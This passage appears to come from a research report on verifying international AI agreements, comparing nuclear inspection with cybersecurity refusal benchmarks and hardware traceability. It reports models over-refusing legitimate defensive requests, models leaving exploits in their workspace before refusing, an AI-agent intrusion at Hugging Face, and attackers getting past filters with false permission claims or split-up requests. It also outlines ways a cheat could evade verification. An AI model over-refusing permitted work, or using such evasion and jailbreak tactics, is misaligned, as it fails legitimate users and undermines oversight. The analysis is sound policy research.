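More trouble came from a more revealing instrument, an X-ray machine that the Americans installed at the Votkinsk missile factory to look inside railcars carrying missiles. In March 1990 a dispute over the machine led to what officials believed was the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1990). It began operating later that month, after the two sides changed its equipment and procedures to meet Soviet concerns.

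The neutron detector, by contrast, remained in use for decades. Inspectors used it under two later treaties, START and New START, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled practical questions under START, specified the detector's design down to the polyethylene around the sensors. When American engineers built a new version, Russian experts examined it for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

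### A yes or a no

Those treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, and they did not verify that warheads were dismantled. A government that promised to destroy 500 warheads could destroy 500 fakes and hide the real ones. To catch this, inspectors would need to measure the warheads closely, which could reveal how they work. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of revealing this information has kept such measurements out of practical use for more than fifty years.

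An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. It takes detailed measurements, compares them with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

Under a program that ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began designing a system to check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether there was more than a set amount. Russian scientists eventually built the system with American money and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). By then the political effort behind it had ended, and no treaty has used it.

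Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007. Their device tests whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. The partners tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its analysis, and tested it on standard samples in 2014. It worked in the laboratory, but the partners' paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), calls it a research tool and says it would be hard to use in real inspections.

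A reliable instrument is of limited use to inspectors who don't know enough about the building or the container being inspected. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians playing inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons site, where their hosts would not show them building plans or discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts could fool a radiation detector, and they left without a workable inspection plan.

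The host and the inspector also both have to trust the instrument. The host worries that it might secretly store data, and the inspector worries that the host might have rigged it to give a passing result. Modern chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to check. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with no digital electronics. It has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to test by hand, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal.

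The device sends pulses of neutrons through an object. Different forms of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so a full record of arrival times would reveal a lot about what the object contains. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows. It distinguished highly enriched uranium plates, standing in for a real weapon part, from depleted uranium plates, standing in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues haven't worked out how two governments would certify the components or check the detector and the neutron source.

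Another approach avoids collecting the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrates a way to confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. In its protocol, the host secretly loads the detectors with a kind of negative image of a genuine warhead. If the inspected object matches, its image and the negative cancel out, and the inspector sees a uniform result. The method still depends on the first warhead being genuine. Kowitt and colleagues suggest taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, since a government is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defense.

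### What carries over to AI

All three problems involved telling prohibited activities or objects from permitted ones. None of the instruments could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, or needed to. Verification relied on a physical signal, an agreed reference, equipment both sides could trust, and a way to limit what inspectors learned. Of the three, warhead inspection has come closest to failing the requirement for trusted equipment, and it is the only one that no treaty has put into practice.

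AI produces physical signals mainly through the hardware it runs on. Proposals for monitoring computing power build on signs such as the large amount of electricity that big data centers use. Fujimoto and Benz emphasize that there is no agreed signal inside the model comparable to the neutron count.

An agreed reference would be hard to keep up to date. An SS-25 measured in 1989 would have given much the same reading years later, but a developer can change what a model does with a little extra training. Researchers would also have few real examples to study, because states are unlikely to hand over their military models. Seismologists could study thousands of earthquakes and hundreds of known explosions.

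Equipment for inspecting AI systems may be even harder to trust. Kowitt and colleagues could build their instrument without modern chips, but AI inspectors cannot avoid those chips, because the systems they want to check run on them.

The idea of a yes-or-no answer carries over best to AI. A trusted computer could run an agreed test on a secret model and report only whether it passed. But the owner might submit a harmless model and use another, much as a state might present a fake warhead, so inspectors would also need proof that the tested model was the one in use.

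Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about rules on training large models. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking such rules through the chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and all of them grew out of weaker ones, which is a good reason to start with modest checks. The rules Baker considers could cover more than the amount of computing. For example, one would stop a model's training once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. But checking rules about training would not show what the owner does with the finished model.

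Measurement research came before agreement in some of these cases, but it did not produce agreement by itself. Seismologists met the American standard of 1963 within a few years, yet a complete test ban took until 1996. By contrast, leaders signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before the two sides settled the neutron procedures. Prototype information barriers have existed since at least 2009 but have not led to a treaty on warheads. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but still advises AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

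## Telling attack from defense in cybersecurity

Software gives off no signal like the neutrons and tremors that nuclear inspectors could measure. But computer security offers plenty of examples to study, because people constantly ask AI models for help breaking into systems or protecting them. The companies that run the models have to decide which requests to answer, and researchers have begun to measure how well the companies make those decisions.

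### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

Attackers and defenders both start with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that somebody could abuse. One example from 2016 is in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. One of its functions handled errors badly, so PHP could write data outside the memory set aside for it. Someone who knows only this could explain the problem but couldn't use it to break into anything.

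The next step is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. For the PHP flaw, making the program crash is enough. Defenders need these demonstrations to weed out mistaken reports, and they can rerun one after a repair to check that the flaw is gone. Attackers use them as a starting point for building an attack.

After that, attackers and defenders do different work. An attacker turns the demonstration into an exploit, which makes the program do what the attacker wants. A published exploit for the PHP flaw, for example, gives an outsider control of the server. A defender writes a patch, tests it and gets it onto the machines that run the program.

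Even here, attack and defense overlap, because defenders write exploits too. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and a working exploit can show whether a flaw needs urgent repair. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to study the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google, but a criminal could have done the same work up to that point.

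### Scoring how close a request comes to an attack

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) turned these steps into a test for AI models. The researchers collected 430 tasks from public records of software flaws and from hacking exercises. For each task, they asked a model to find and explain a flaw, to demonstrate it, and to exploit it. These were three separate requests, making 1,290 per model, and each started afresh in a sealed-off environment without internet access.

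They treated all requests for analysis as safe and all requests for exploits as risky. Demonstrations vary more, so three security experts scored each one by how much work would remain before somebody could misuse it:

| Score | What a minimal demonstration gives an attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Proof that the flaw exists. An attack would still take major new research. | An overlong folder name crashes a text editor. |
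| **2** | A limited foothold that helps with later work. | A flaw in a browser may let an outsider corrupt its memory, but not yet run code. |
| **3** | A dangerous ability that still needs adapting to a target. | An outsider can make a server send requests to private services on its own network. |
| **4** | An attack, or something that becomes one after a trivial change. | A server runs whatever commands an outsider sends it. |

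For their main results, Saebo and colleagues drew the line between levels 2 and 3, classing 157 demonstrations as safe and 273 as risky. They checked the scale by giving two AI models working demonstrations and asking for exploits. With a level 4 demonstration, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 without it. At level 3, DeepSeek's gain was smaller, from 14 to 17 of 24, although the other model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, improved from 11 to 18.

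The scale therefore measures something real, but experts find it hard to apply. Two experts scoring the same demonstration gave it exactly the same score only 52.5% of the time, and they agreed on whether the request was safe 82.4% of the time. These experts worked from the same written instructions and had no stake in the answer, whereas inspectors from rival states would have one, as the experts at Geneva did in 1932.

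### What ten models did

Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five of the closed models refused every risky request by refusing all demonstrations, including the 157 safe ones. Most of them also refused some requests for analysis. Overall, these five refused between 28% and 62% of safe requests.

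None of the ten models sorted requests as well as a simple rule that ignores the risk scores. The benchmark's main measure adds the share of safe requests a model answers to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracts 1. Perfect sorting scores 1, while answering everything or refusing everything scores 0. The rule, which allows all analysis and refuses everything else, would answer 430 of the 587 safe requests and score 0.733. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

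The two remaining closed models answered some requests for demonstrations but were poor at telling safe requests from risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe requests and 13% of the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe requests (93%) than the risky ones (76%). In twelve cases, one of these models left a working demonstration or exploit in its workspace before refusing.

The open-weight models rarely refused. GLM 5.3 refused no requests, DeepSeek five and MiMo ten. Among requests whose results the researchers could check automatically, these models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Someone refused by a closed model can therefore get much of the same help from an open-weight one.

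Separate filters run by the companies, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A government with its own copy of the weights could run the model without those filters, but doing so would not give it attack skills if the model had been built without such skills.

Each model was tested only once, so small differences between models' scores mean little. The benchmark's definition of risk matters more, because it counts an exploit as risky even when a penetration tester requests it with the owner's permission. A perfect score would show that a model can separate the requests this definition permits from those it prohibits, but not that it can tell defensive users from offensive ones.

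### When defenders ask for help

For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was for defense, so every refusal was a mistake. They also counted evasive and deliberately vague answers as refusals.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Llama 3.3 refused the fewest (6.6%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most (19.5%), with GPT-4o in between. All three date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern of mistakes is still informative. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways into it) and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious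 software, but none about reading logs.

The models seem to refuse requests that closely resemble harmful material, as much defensive work does. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from suspicious words and claims of permission alone, they did little better than chance, so simple word-matching doesn't explain the refusals. A numerical summary of each request's overall meaning predicted them much better.

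The models refused 21.8% of student requests that claimed permission with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), but only 11.6% of requests without such a phrase. When the researchers rewrote those requests to remove the phrases, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation is that people trying to trick a model often claim to be security researchers, so the models have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. The study included no attackers, so it can't show how many attackers the models would help if they accepted such claims more readily.

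Newer models still react differently to claims about who the user is. Saebo and colleagues added a short paragraph of background to 50 of their tasks, presenting the user as a student, a company's security engineer, a hired tester or somebody running a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious, and the share of safe requests it answered fell from 53% to as low as 37%. GPT-5.6 Terra became less cautious. When the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, the share of risky requests it refused fell from 55% to 21%. An attacker can type the same words as a student, so a company that relies on these claims can't reliably tell the two apart.

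Refusals also hindered defenders during a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

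The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log from leaving the company. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the intrusion during a test, confirmed that the defenders were already using their own open-source models when it contacted them. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, but it advised other companies to have their own model ready before an attack.

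### Judging the request by what it would do

If stated purposes are unreliable, a filter could ignore them, as Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, three leading models received the same request with two different introductions. All three refused one version and complied with the other, although the effect would have been identical.

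Their framework replaces the question of what the user wants with five others:

- How much of an attack would the answer carry out?
- How much harm could that attack do?
- How much expertise does the answer require?
- How much would it improve somebody's defenses?
- How often do legitimate users ask for this?

Asking a model to look for security flaws in code gives an attacker only a little help. Asking it to write exploits for those flaws as well gives much more. If the attacker also asks it to find vulnerable targets online and run the exploits, the model carries out most of the attack. Each company decides how to weigh a request's potential for harm against its benefit to defenders. A strict company might accept only requests with low potential for harm and at least a moderate benefit. Hugging Face's requests would probably have passed, since Linder and colleagues rate searching a network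 log for intrusions as a significant benefit.

The framework can also separate requests that look alike. Suppose one user wants a program to start automatically on a Windows computer, and another wants the same on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogs of attack techniques put both requests in the same category. The framework rates the second as more dangerous because it takes more skill, fewer legitimate users need it, and the device is less likely to detect an intruder.

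A rule about effects is almost the reverse of the Biological Weapons Convention, which permits or forbids the same germs according to their purpose. Its advantage is that nobody has to judge intent. But it treats a penetration tester and a criminal hacker alike if they ask for the same thing, so an AI following it must either refuse the tester or help the criminal.

It also needs somebody to answer the five questions, and Linder and colleagues don't offer a way to automate this. Experts disagreed about how much skill some requests called for, and their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request depended heavily on where the experts had worked. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless, as happened in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Catching this requires looking at a user's requests together, even if the user spreads them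 over several conversations or accounts.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if attacks are rare. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is part of an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998. The share of alarms that are right is

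99 / (99 + 1,998) = 99 / 2,097 ≈ 0.047

or about 5%. Catching the last attack would barely change this figure. For half the alarms to be right, the filter would have to flag only about 0.1% of innocent requests, a twentieth as many.

A test that contains many attacks can hide this problem. More than half the requests in CyberDualEval count as risky, so 703 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals (81%) were right. The share of correct refusals would be far lower among ordinary customers, who send fewer risky requests.

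A second filter would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Of the 2,097 flagged requests, it would flag about 98 attacks and only 40 innocent requests again, so 71% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two filters that check the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes. A company can get more independent evidence by finding out who is making the requests.

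### Checking the user instead of the request

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. To address this, both OpenAI and Anthropic now relax the filters for people and organizations that prove who they are and what they do.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI says its program, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as analyzing malicious software, responding to intrusions and checking patches. Daybreak Red is open only to approved organizations and covers advanced research and authorized attacks on their own or a client's systems. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard filters for Blue users. The most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a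 further approval.

How often OpenAI's models answer dangerous cybersecurity requests depends heavily on the user's level of access. In August, OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on the same model and available to Red users, answered 95.0%. The requests were equally dangerous in each case, but OpenAI had decided to trust Red users with the answers.

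Anthropic has had three levels of access since October. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Defense Access covers security teams and individual researchers, Red Team Access covers organizations that test systems by attacking them, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight controls. Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. A company's red team must provide evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report from a past test, and confirm that someone in charge of the system authorizes each test in advance. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25.

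By default, Anthropic keeps approved users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw their access at any time. Some activities remain off limits at every level of access, including extortion, large-scale data destruction, and anything requested for a stated malicious purpose. Attackers have a reason to pose as defenders, so claims of good intentions prove little, but the rule against stated malicious purposes is still sensible because few defenders would claim to be attackers.

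These programs use authorization to separate permitted from prohibited uses. OpenAI counts even a dual-use activity as abuse if the user acts maliciously, lacks permission or goes beyond it. A tester and a criminal may run the same exploit, but only the tester has the system owner's consent, which a company can check. The checks can still fail if a thief steals an approved account or an approved employee turns to crime. They also don't apply to people who use open-weight models.

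### Finding flaws and fixing them

Approval to use a model for defense doesn't ensure that the results protect anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before such models spread. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early summer.

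Each of these flaws was as dangerous after its discovery as before. Defenders can use a list of unrepaired flaws to plan repairs, but attackers can use the same list to choose targets. OpenAI wrote in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that a vulnerability report does not protect an organization. Somebody has to work out which systems are at risk, develop a fix and get it into use. Publishing the fix can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

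Fixing flaws has become the bottleneck. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organizations warned that attackers will likely overwhelm many organizations in the near term by using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. CyberScoop also reported that users of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This shows that AI can speed up repairs too, but the figure can't be subtracted from the partners' 10,000 because the two come from different models and users.

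Both companies have shifted money and effort toward fixing flaws. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools meant to find flaws and automate the whole process of patching them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws secret. For many of them, it has published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once a fix exists, Anthropic can release the details and anyone can check that they match the hash, which proves that the company had those details when it published the hash.

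Patching a flaw is also better evidence of defensive aims than finding one. A government that reports a flaw to the software's maker gives up much of its ability to exploit it, and outsiders can see the fix. Jervis similarly argued that a state can show peaceful intentions by doing without weapons useful for attack. But a government could report a hundred flaws and secretly keep the five most useful for attack, and its rivals would see only the fixes.

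### What a company can see that a rival state cannot

A company that sells access to a model is unusually well placed to judge its users. It can read their requests, demand identity documents, keep records and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Users put up with this because they want the model. But the filters around the best closed models still block more than a quarter of the safe requests in CyberDualEval.

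A state watching a rival has almost none of these advantages. The rival can run its own model on its own computers, without anyone else's filter. It could hand over usage records, but it would choose which ones. If it already has the weights, other states can't stop it from using the model by cutting off access.

Identity is also much less informative between states. Once a company knows that an unfamiliar customer really is a bank's security team, it can guess fairly well what the customer will do. A government already knows who its rival is but not what the rival intends, and the same military or intelligence service may both protect its own country's networks and break into other people's.

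Authorization is no better for telling attack from defense. The owner of a computer system can permit a test, and a court can punish somebody who breaks in without permission. But a military hacker also has permission, from the government that ordered the attack, so attackers and defenders would both pass a check based only on their superiors' approval.

Anthropic's rules reflect some of these difficulties. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, one reason for turning an organization down is the risk that somebody could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so verification is least reliable for the users who matter most to arms control.

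A mistake also has different consequences for a company than for a state. A company that wrongly blocks a customer can apologize and restore access, and it can adjust its filter after thousands of such cases. A state deals with a handful of rivals and may have to act on a single alarm. If it wrongly accuses a rival of preparing an attack, that rival may start preparing one.

Programs that give defenders better tools can even add to the suspicion. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic knows that an approved tester has permission to attack a particular power grid to protect it, but Chinese officials know only that organizations vetted with the US government's help can now use some of the world's best models to practice attacking power grids.

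## Traceability: marks, records and hardware checks

A state watching a rival, unlike an AI company watching its customers, must rely on records from the rival's own machines, so it needs records it can trust despite their source. Research on traceability might supply some of them. Traceability covers three separate tasks: finding out where a model came from, what ran on which chips, and who was behind an action. For example, a government could prove exactly which model its data center ran without revealing who had used that model to break into a foreign bank.

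### Where a model came from

The simplest identifier for a model is a hash of its weights, the same kind of short code that Anthropic publishes for unpatched software flaws. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely. If a developer registers a model's hash, an inspector can later check that a file contains the registered model.

To record the model's origin as well, the developer writes a statement of who trained it and how, and uses a secret digital key to sign the statement together with the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Engineers call this signed provenance. The signature does not prove that the statement is true.

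Hashes can't expose a copied model if somebody wants to hide its origin, because a little extra training changes the hash. Investigators then need a fingerprint, a trait that survives small changes. A developer can train a model to answer a few secret prompts in an odd way and later try those prompts on a suspected copy. Investigators can also compare the weights of two models, since light retraining barely changes most weights. But a determined owner may be able to remove the fingerprint by retraining the copy heavily, or by training a new model on the old one's answers. So although a match is good evidence that one model descends from another, investigators can't conclude much from the lack of one.

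The chips used to train a model could provide better evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes chip-generated certificates showing that a particular model resulted from particular code and data. According to the paper, a limited, open-source version already exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes early work of this kind with the company Mithril Security.

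An inspector without such certificates can check a claimed training history by repeating parts of it. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. The inspector picks two neighboring snapshots at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later snapshot. A developer could cheat by splicing together pieces of different training runs, since a random check would probably miss the few joins. It could also submit "training" code that only copies finished weights from a data file.

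One defense is to put the training data in a verifiably random order, which a cheat can't arrange in advance. Another is to test whether each snapshot has memorized the most recent examples best, as a real one should. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have run only limited experiments on these defenses. Random ordering is also impossible when a model generates its own data during training, as leading models now commonly do.

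### What ran on which chips

Most proposals for checking AI agreements concentrate on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, gives the main reason, which is that the most advanced AI can't do without large amounts of computing power. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study lists what states would need to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors international limits on AI.)

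The first step is an inventory, in which each state declares its large groups of chips and inspectors follow a random sample from the factory until the owners destroy them. Cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers would help. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to track, because inspectors would have to work out where they had gone.

Attestation is a signed statement of what a chip is running. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which can sign the statement using a secret key inside the chip. The statement is unreliable if the owner can extract the key or get around the approved software, and such features have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip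 is made, and replacing four million advanced AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Recomputation relies less on the owner's chips. If the owner claims that a certain model gave a certain answer to a certain input, an inspector can run the same model on the same input and compare the answers. This comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different numbers each time. Computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips do many such sums in parallel, and the order can vary.

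*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inspectors mostly don't have to accept approximate matches, which could let a cheat hide messages in a model's answers or run extra work. Cankaya ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips, and the results were identical to the last bit whenever the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of work between chips stayed the same. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished.

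The number of requests a chip handled together often changed the rounding too, but the content of the other requests never did. An owner would therefore only have to record that one extra number each time the model ran. Inspectors don't need the same chips, because a program running on ordinary processors predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip. Imitating chips in software is very slow, with an overhead of around 10,000 times according to an expert interviewed for the RAND paper, so this method suits small spot checks. Cankaya tested finished models, and training is harder to repeat exactly.

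Inspectors also need a record, which the owner can't edit, of the data that entered and left a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting this record where the data center connects to the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that recording devices there would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. Recording the traffic between chips inside the building is much harder because there is far more of it.

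The record would contain trade secrets and possibly military secrets, so the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives the inspector only signed hashes, and the owner keeps the data. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a secure computer. Much like the information barriers for warheads, this computer reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

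### One check from start to finish

Imagine that two states, A and B, agree to run only registered models, and only in declared data centers. A declares a data center with 10,000 chips and registers three models. B wants to know whether A is keeping the agreement.

1. **Registration.** A gives B a list of the chips and a hash of each model's weights. B's inspectors visit the building and compare the chips with the list.
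2. **Attestation.** At startup and at random times afterwards, each server signs a statement containing the hash of the model it is running. B compares these hashes with the register. This exposes an unregistered model unless A has found a way to falsify the statements.
3. **Recording.** A device on the outside connection stores a hash of every input and output.
4. **Recomputation.** At the end of the month, B picks 300 recorded outputs at random. For each one, A supplies the input, the settings and the registered model to a secure computer that both states trust. The computer checks the hashes and runs the model again.

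An output from an unregistered model will almost certainly fail to match. Because the device also recorded what came in, A can't invent an input afterwards that would make a registered model produce the same output. If 1% of the recorded outputs came from undeclared work, the chance that B's sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same 300 samples are enough whether the data center produced a million outputs or a billion. Catching a smaller violation takes more samples. If only 0.1% of the outputs came from undeclared work, B would need about 3,000 samples for the same 95% chance of catching it.

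This calculation holds only if B draws the sample from a complete record. If B sampled from A's own list of jobs, it would have no chance of catching undeclared work, because that work wouldn't be listed. B must also count missing data as a failure. If A is allowed to lose 1% of its records, it can discard the ones that show the undeclared work.

False alarms also matter. If one honest sample in 1,000 failed to match, a check of 300 samples would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Monthly checks would then produce false alarms against an honest state about three times a year. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that such frequent mistakes would make the agreement harder to sustain, so exact recomputation is much more valuable than approximate matching.

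Some work leaves little trace on the outside connection. For example, A could train a secret model inside the building and carry it out on a disk. To rule this out, B would have to account for the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the argument A would have to make, which is that too few chip-hours remain for a violation after subtracting all confirmed jobs. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. One percent of that is 72,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 100 chips working all month.

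Power meters can help with the accounting, but they are imprecise. A chip may use anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the job and the software, and its power use doesn't closely follow that percentage. If B underestimated the total by 10%, 1,000 chips could work all month undetected. B would therefore be much better at catching secret use of a model through the outside connection than at catching secret training.

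### What the check misses

A could also do its undeclared work in a hidden data center instead of the declared one. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If B had a 95% chance of catching undeclared work in the declared data center but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, its chance of catching A would be about 30%, and better recomputation wouldn't raise it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the proposal for recording traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared computers.

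To find hidden data centers, B would need to track chips, study satellite images and suppliers' records, and use its spies. A could build underground or underwater, but it would then need specialized contractors, some of whom might talk. AI development has also involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. But as AI takes over more of the work, a secret project needs fewer people who could reveal it. A could also spread its training over many small sites, which would be harder to spot than one large one.

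The check also doesn't show what a permitted model is used for. Suppose A's army uses a registered model to plan an air defense on Monday and an invasion on Tuesday. B recomputes both answers, and both match. The agreement is about which models run where, so the check can distinguish permitted from prohibited activity, but not offensive from defensive uses, or even military from civilian ones.

In principle, the secure computer could examine the inputs too. Somebody would have to write a test that recognizes an invasion plan, and A would have to let the test run on its army's requests. Turning a policy goal into a precise technical rule is a separate, unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

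### Who was behind an action

Investigators usually trace an action backwards. Suppose an AI agent has broken into a company's network. If the agent's provider gave it an identifier, a signed credential linking it to a customer's account, the services it used could record that identifier with each action. Investigators would follow the company's activity log to the agent, then to the provider and the account, and finally to a person or government. Each step depends on somebody having kept records and being willing to share them. An attacker can break this chain by stealing an account, or avoid it by running an open-weight model that has no identifier.

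Tracing an attack through records can work well when everyone cooperates. Hugging Face had its own log of the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers used Anthropic's servers, so the company could study their accounts and requests. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. If the attackers had run their own model instead, investigators would have had only the traces on the victims' side and whatever their intelligence services could find.

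Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it is hard to deter an attack by threatening punishment if the attacker cannot be identified. It is obvious who launched a large missile strike, but a state might hope to hide its role in a cyberattack, a sabotage operation or an assassination. Mueller considers better attribution clearly desirable, partly because most measures that protect a country's AI systems give it little new power to attack. Logs and identifiers give little such power, but some of the best evidence about an attacker comes from spying inside its networks, and the same access could be used for an attack.

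Investigators of a treaty violation may also need to know whether a cloud company or its customer broke the rules, and whether a government was behind either of them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and governments to report violations they are well placed to notice. Failing to report a violation would then be evidence against them, though weaker evidence if the violation was easy to miss, since an innocent company might also have failed to report it.

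Attribution comes closer than other kinds of traceability to distinguishing attack from defense, because it concerns acts whose effects are already visible. But like any log, it comes too late to give early warning.

### Making military systems look different

States could create differences between military and civilian AI instead of looking for existing ones. Vaynman and Volpe, who expect AI to fall in the "dead zone" for arms control, propose this in the same collection. Under their proposal, a "cartel" of leading states and companies would require every military AI system to carry a watermark, a cryptographic identifier. The watermark would be optional for civilian systems. Military systems might also need special chips, separate networks, and a way for people to follow and audit their reasoning.

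The cartel would audit its members and deny military AI technology to countries that refused its rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe think leading states would gain from this, because visible military strength deters rivals and visible differences keep later agreements possible. Companies could charge governments higher prices and keep access to valuable markets.

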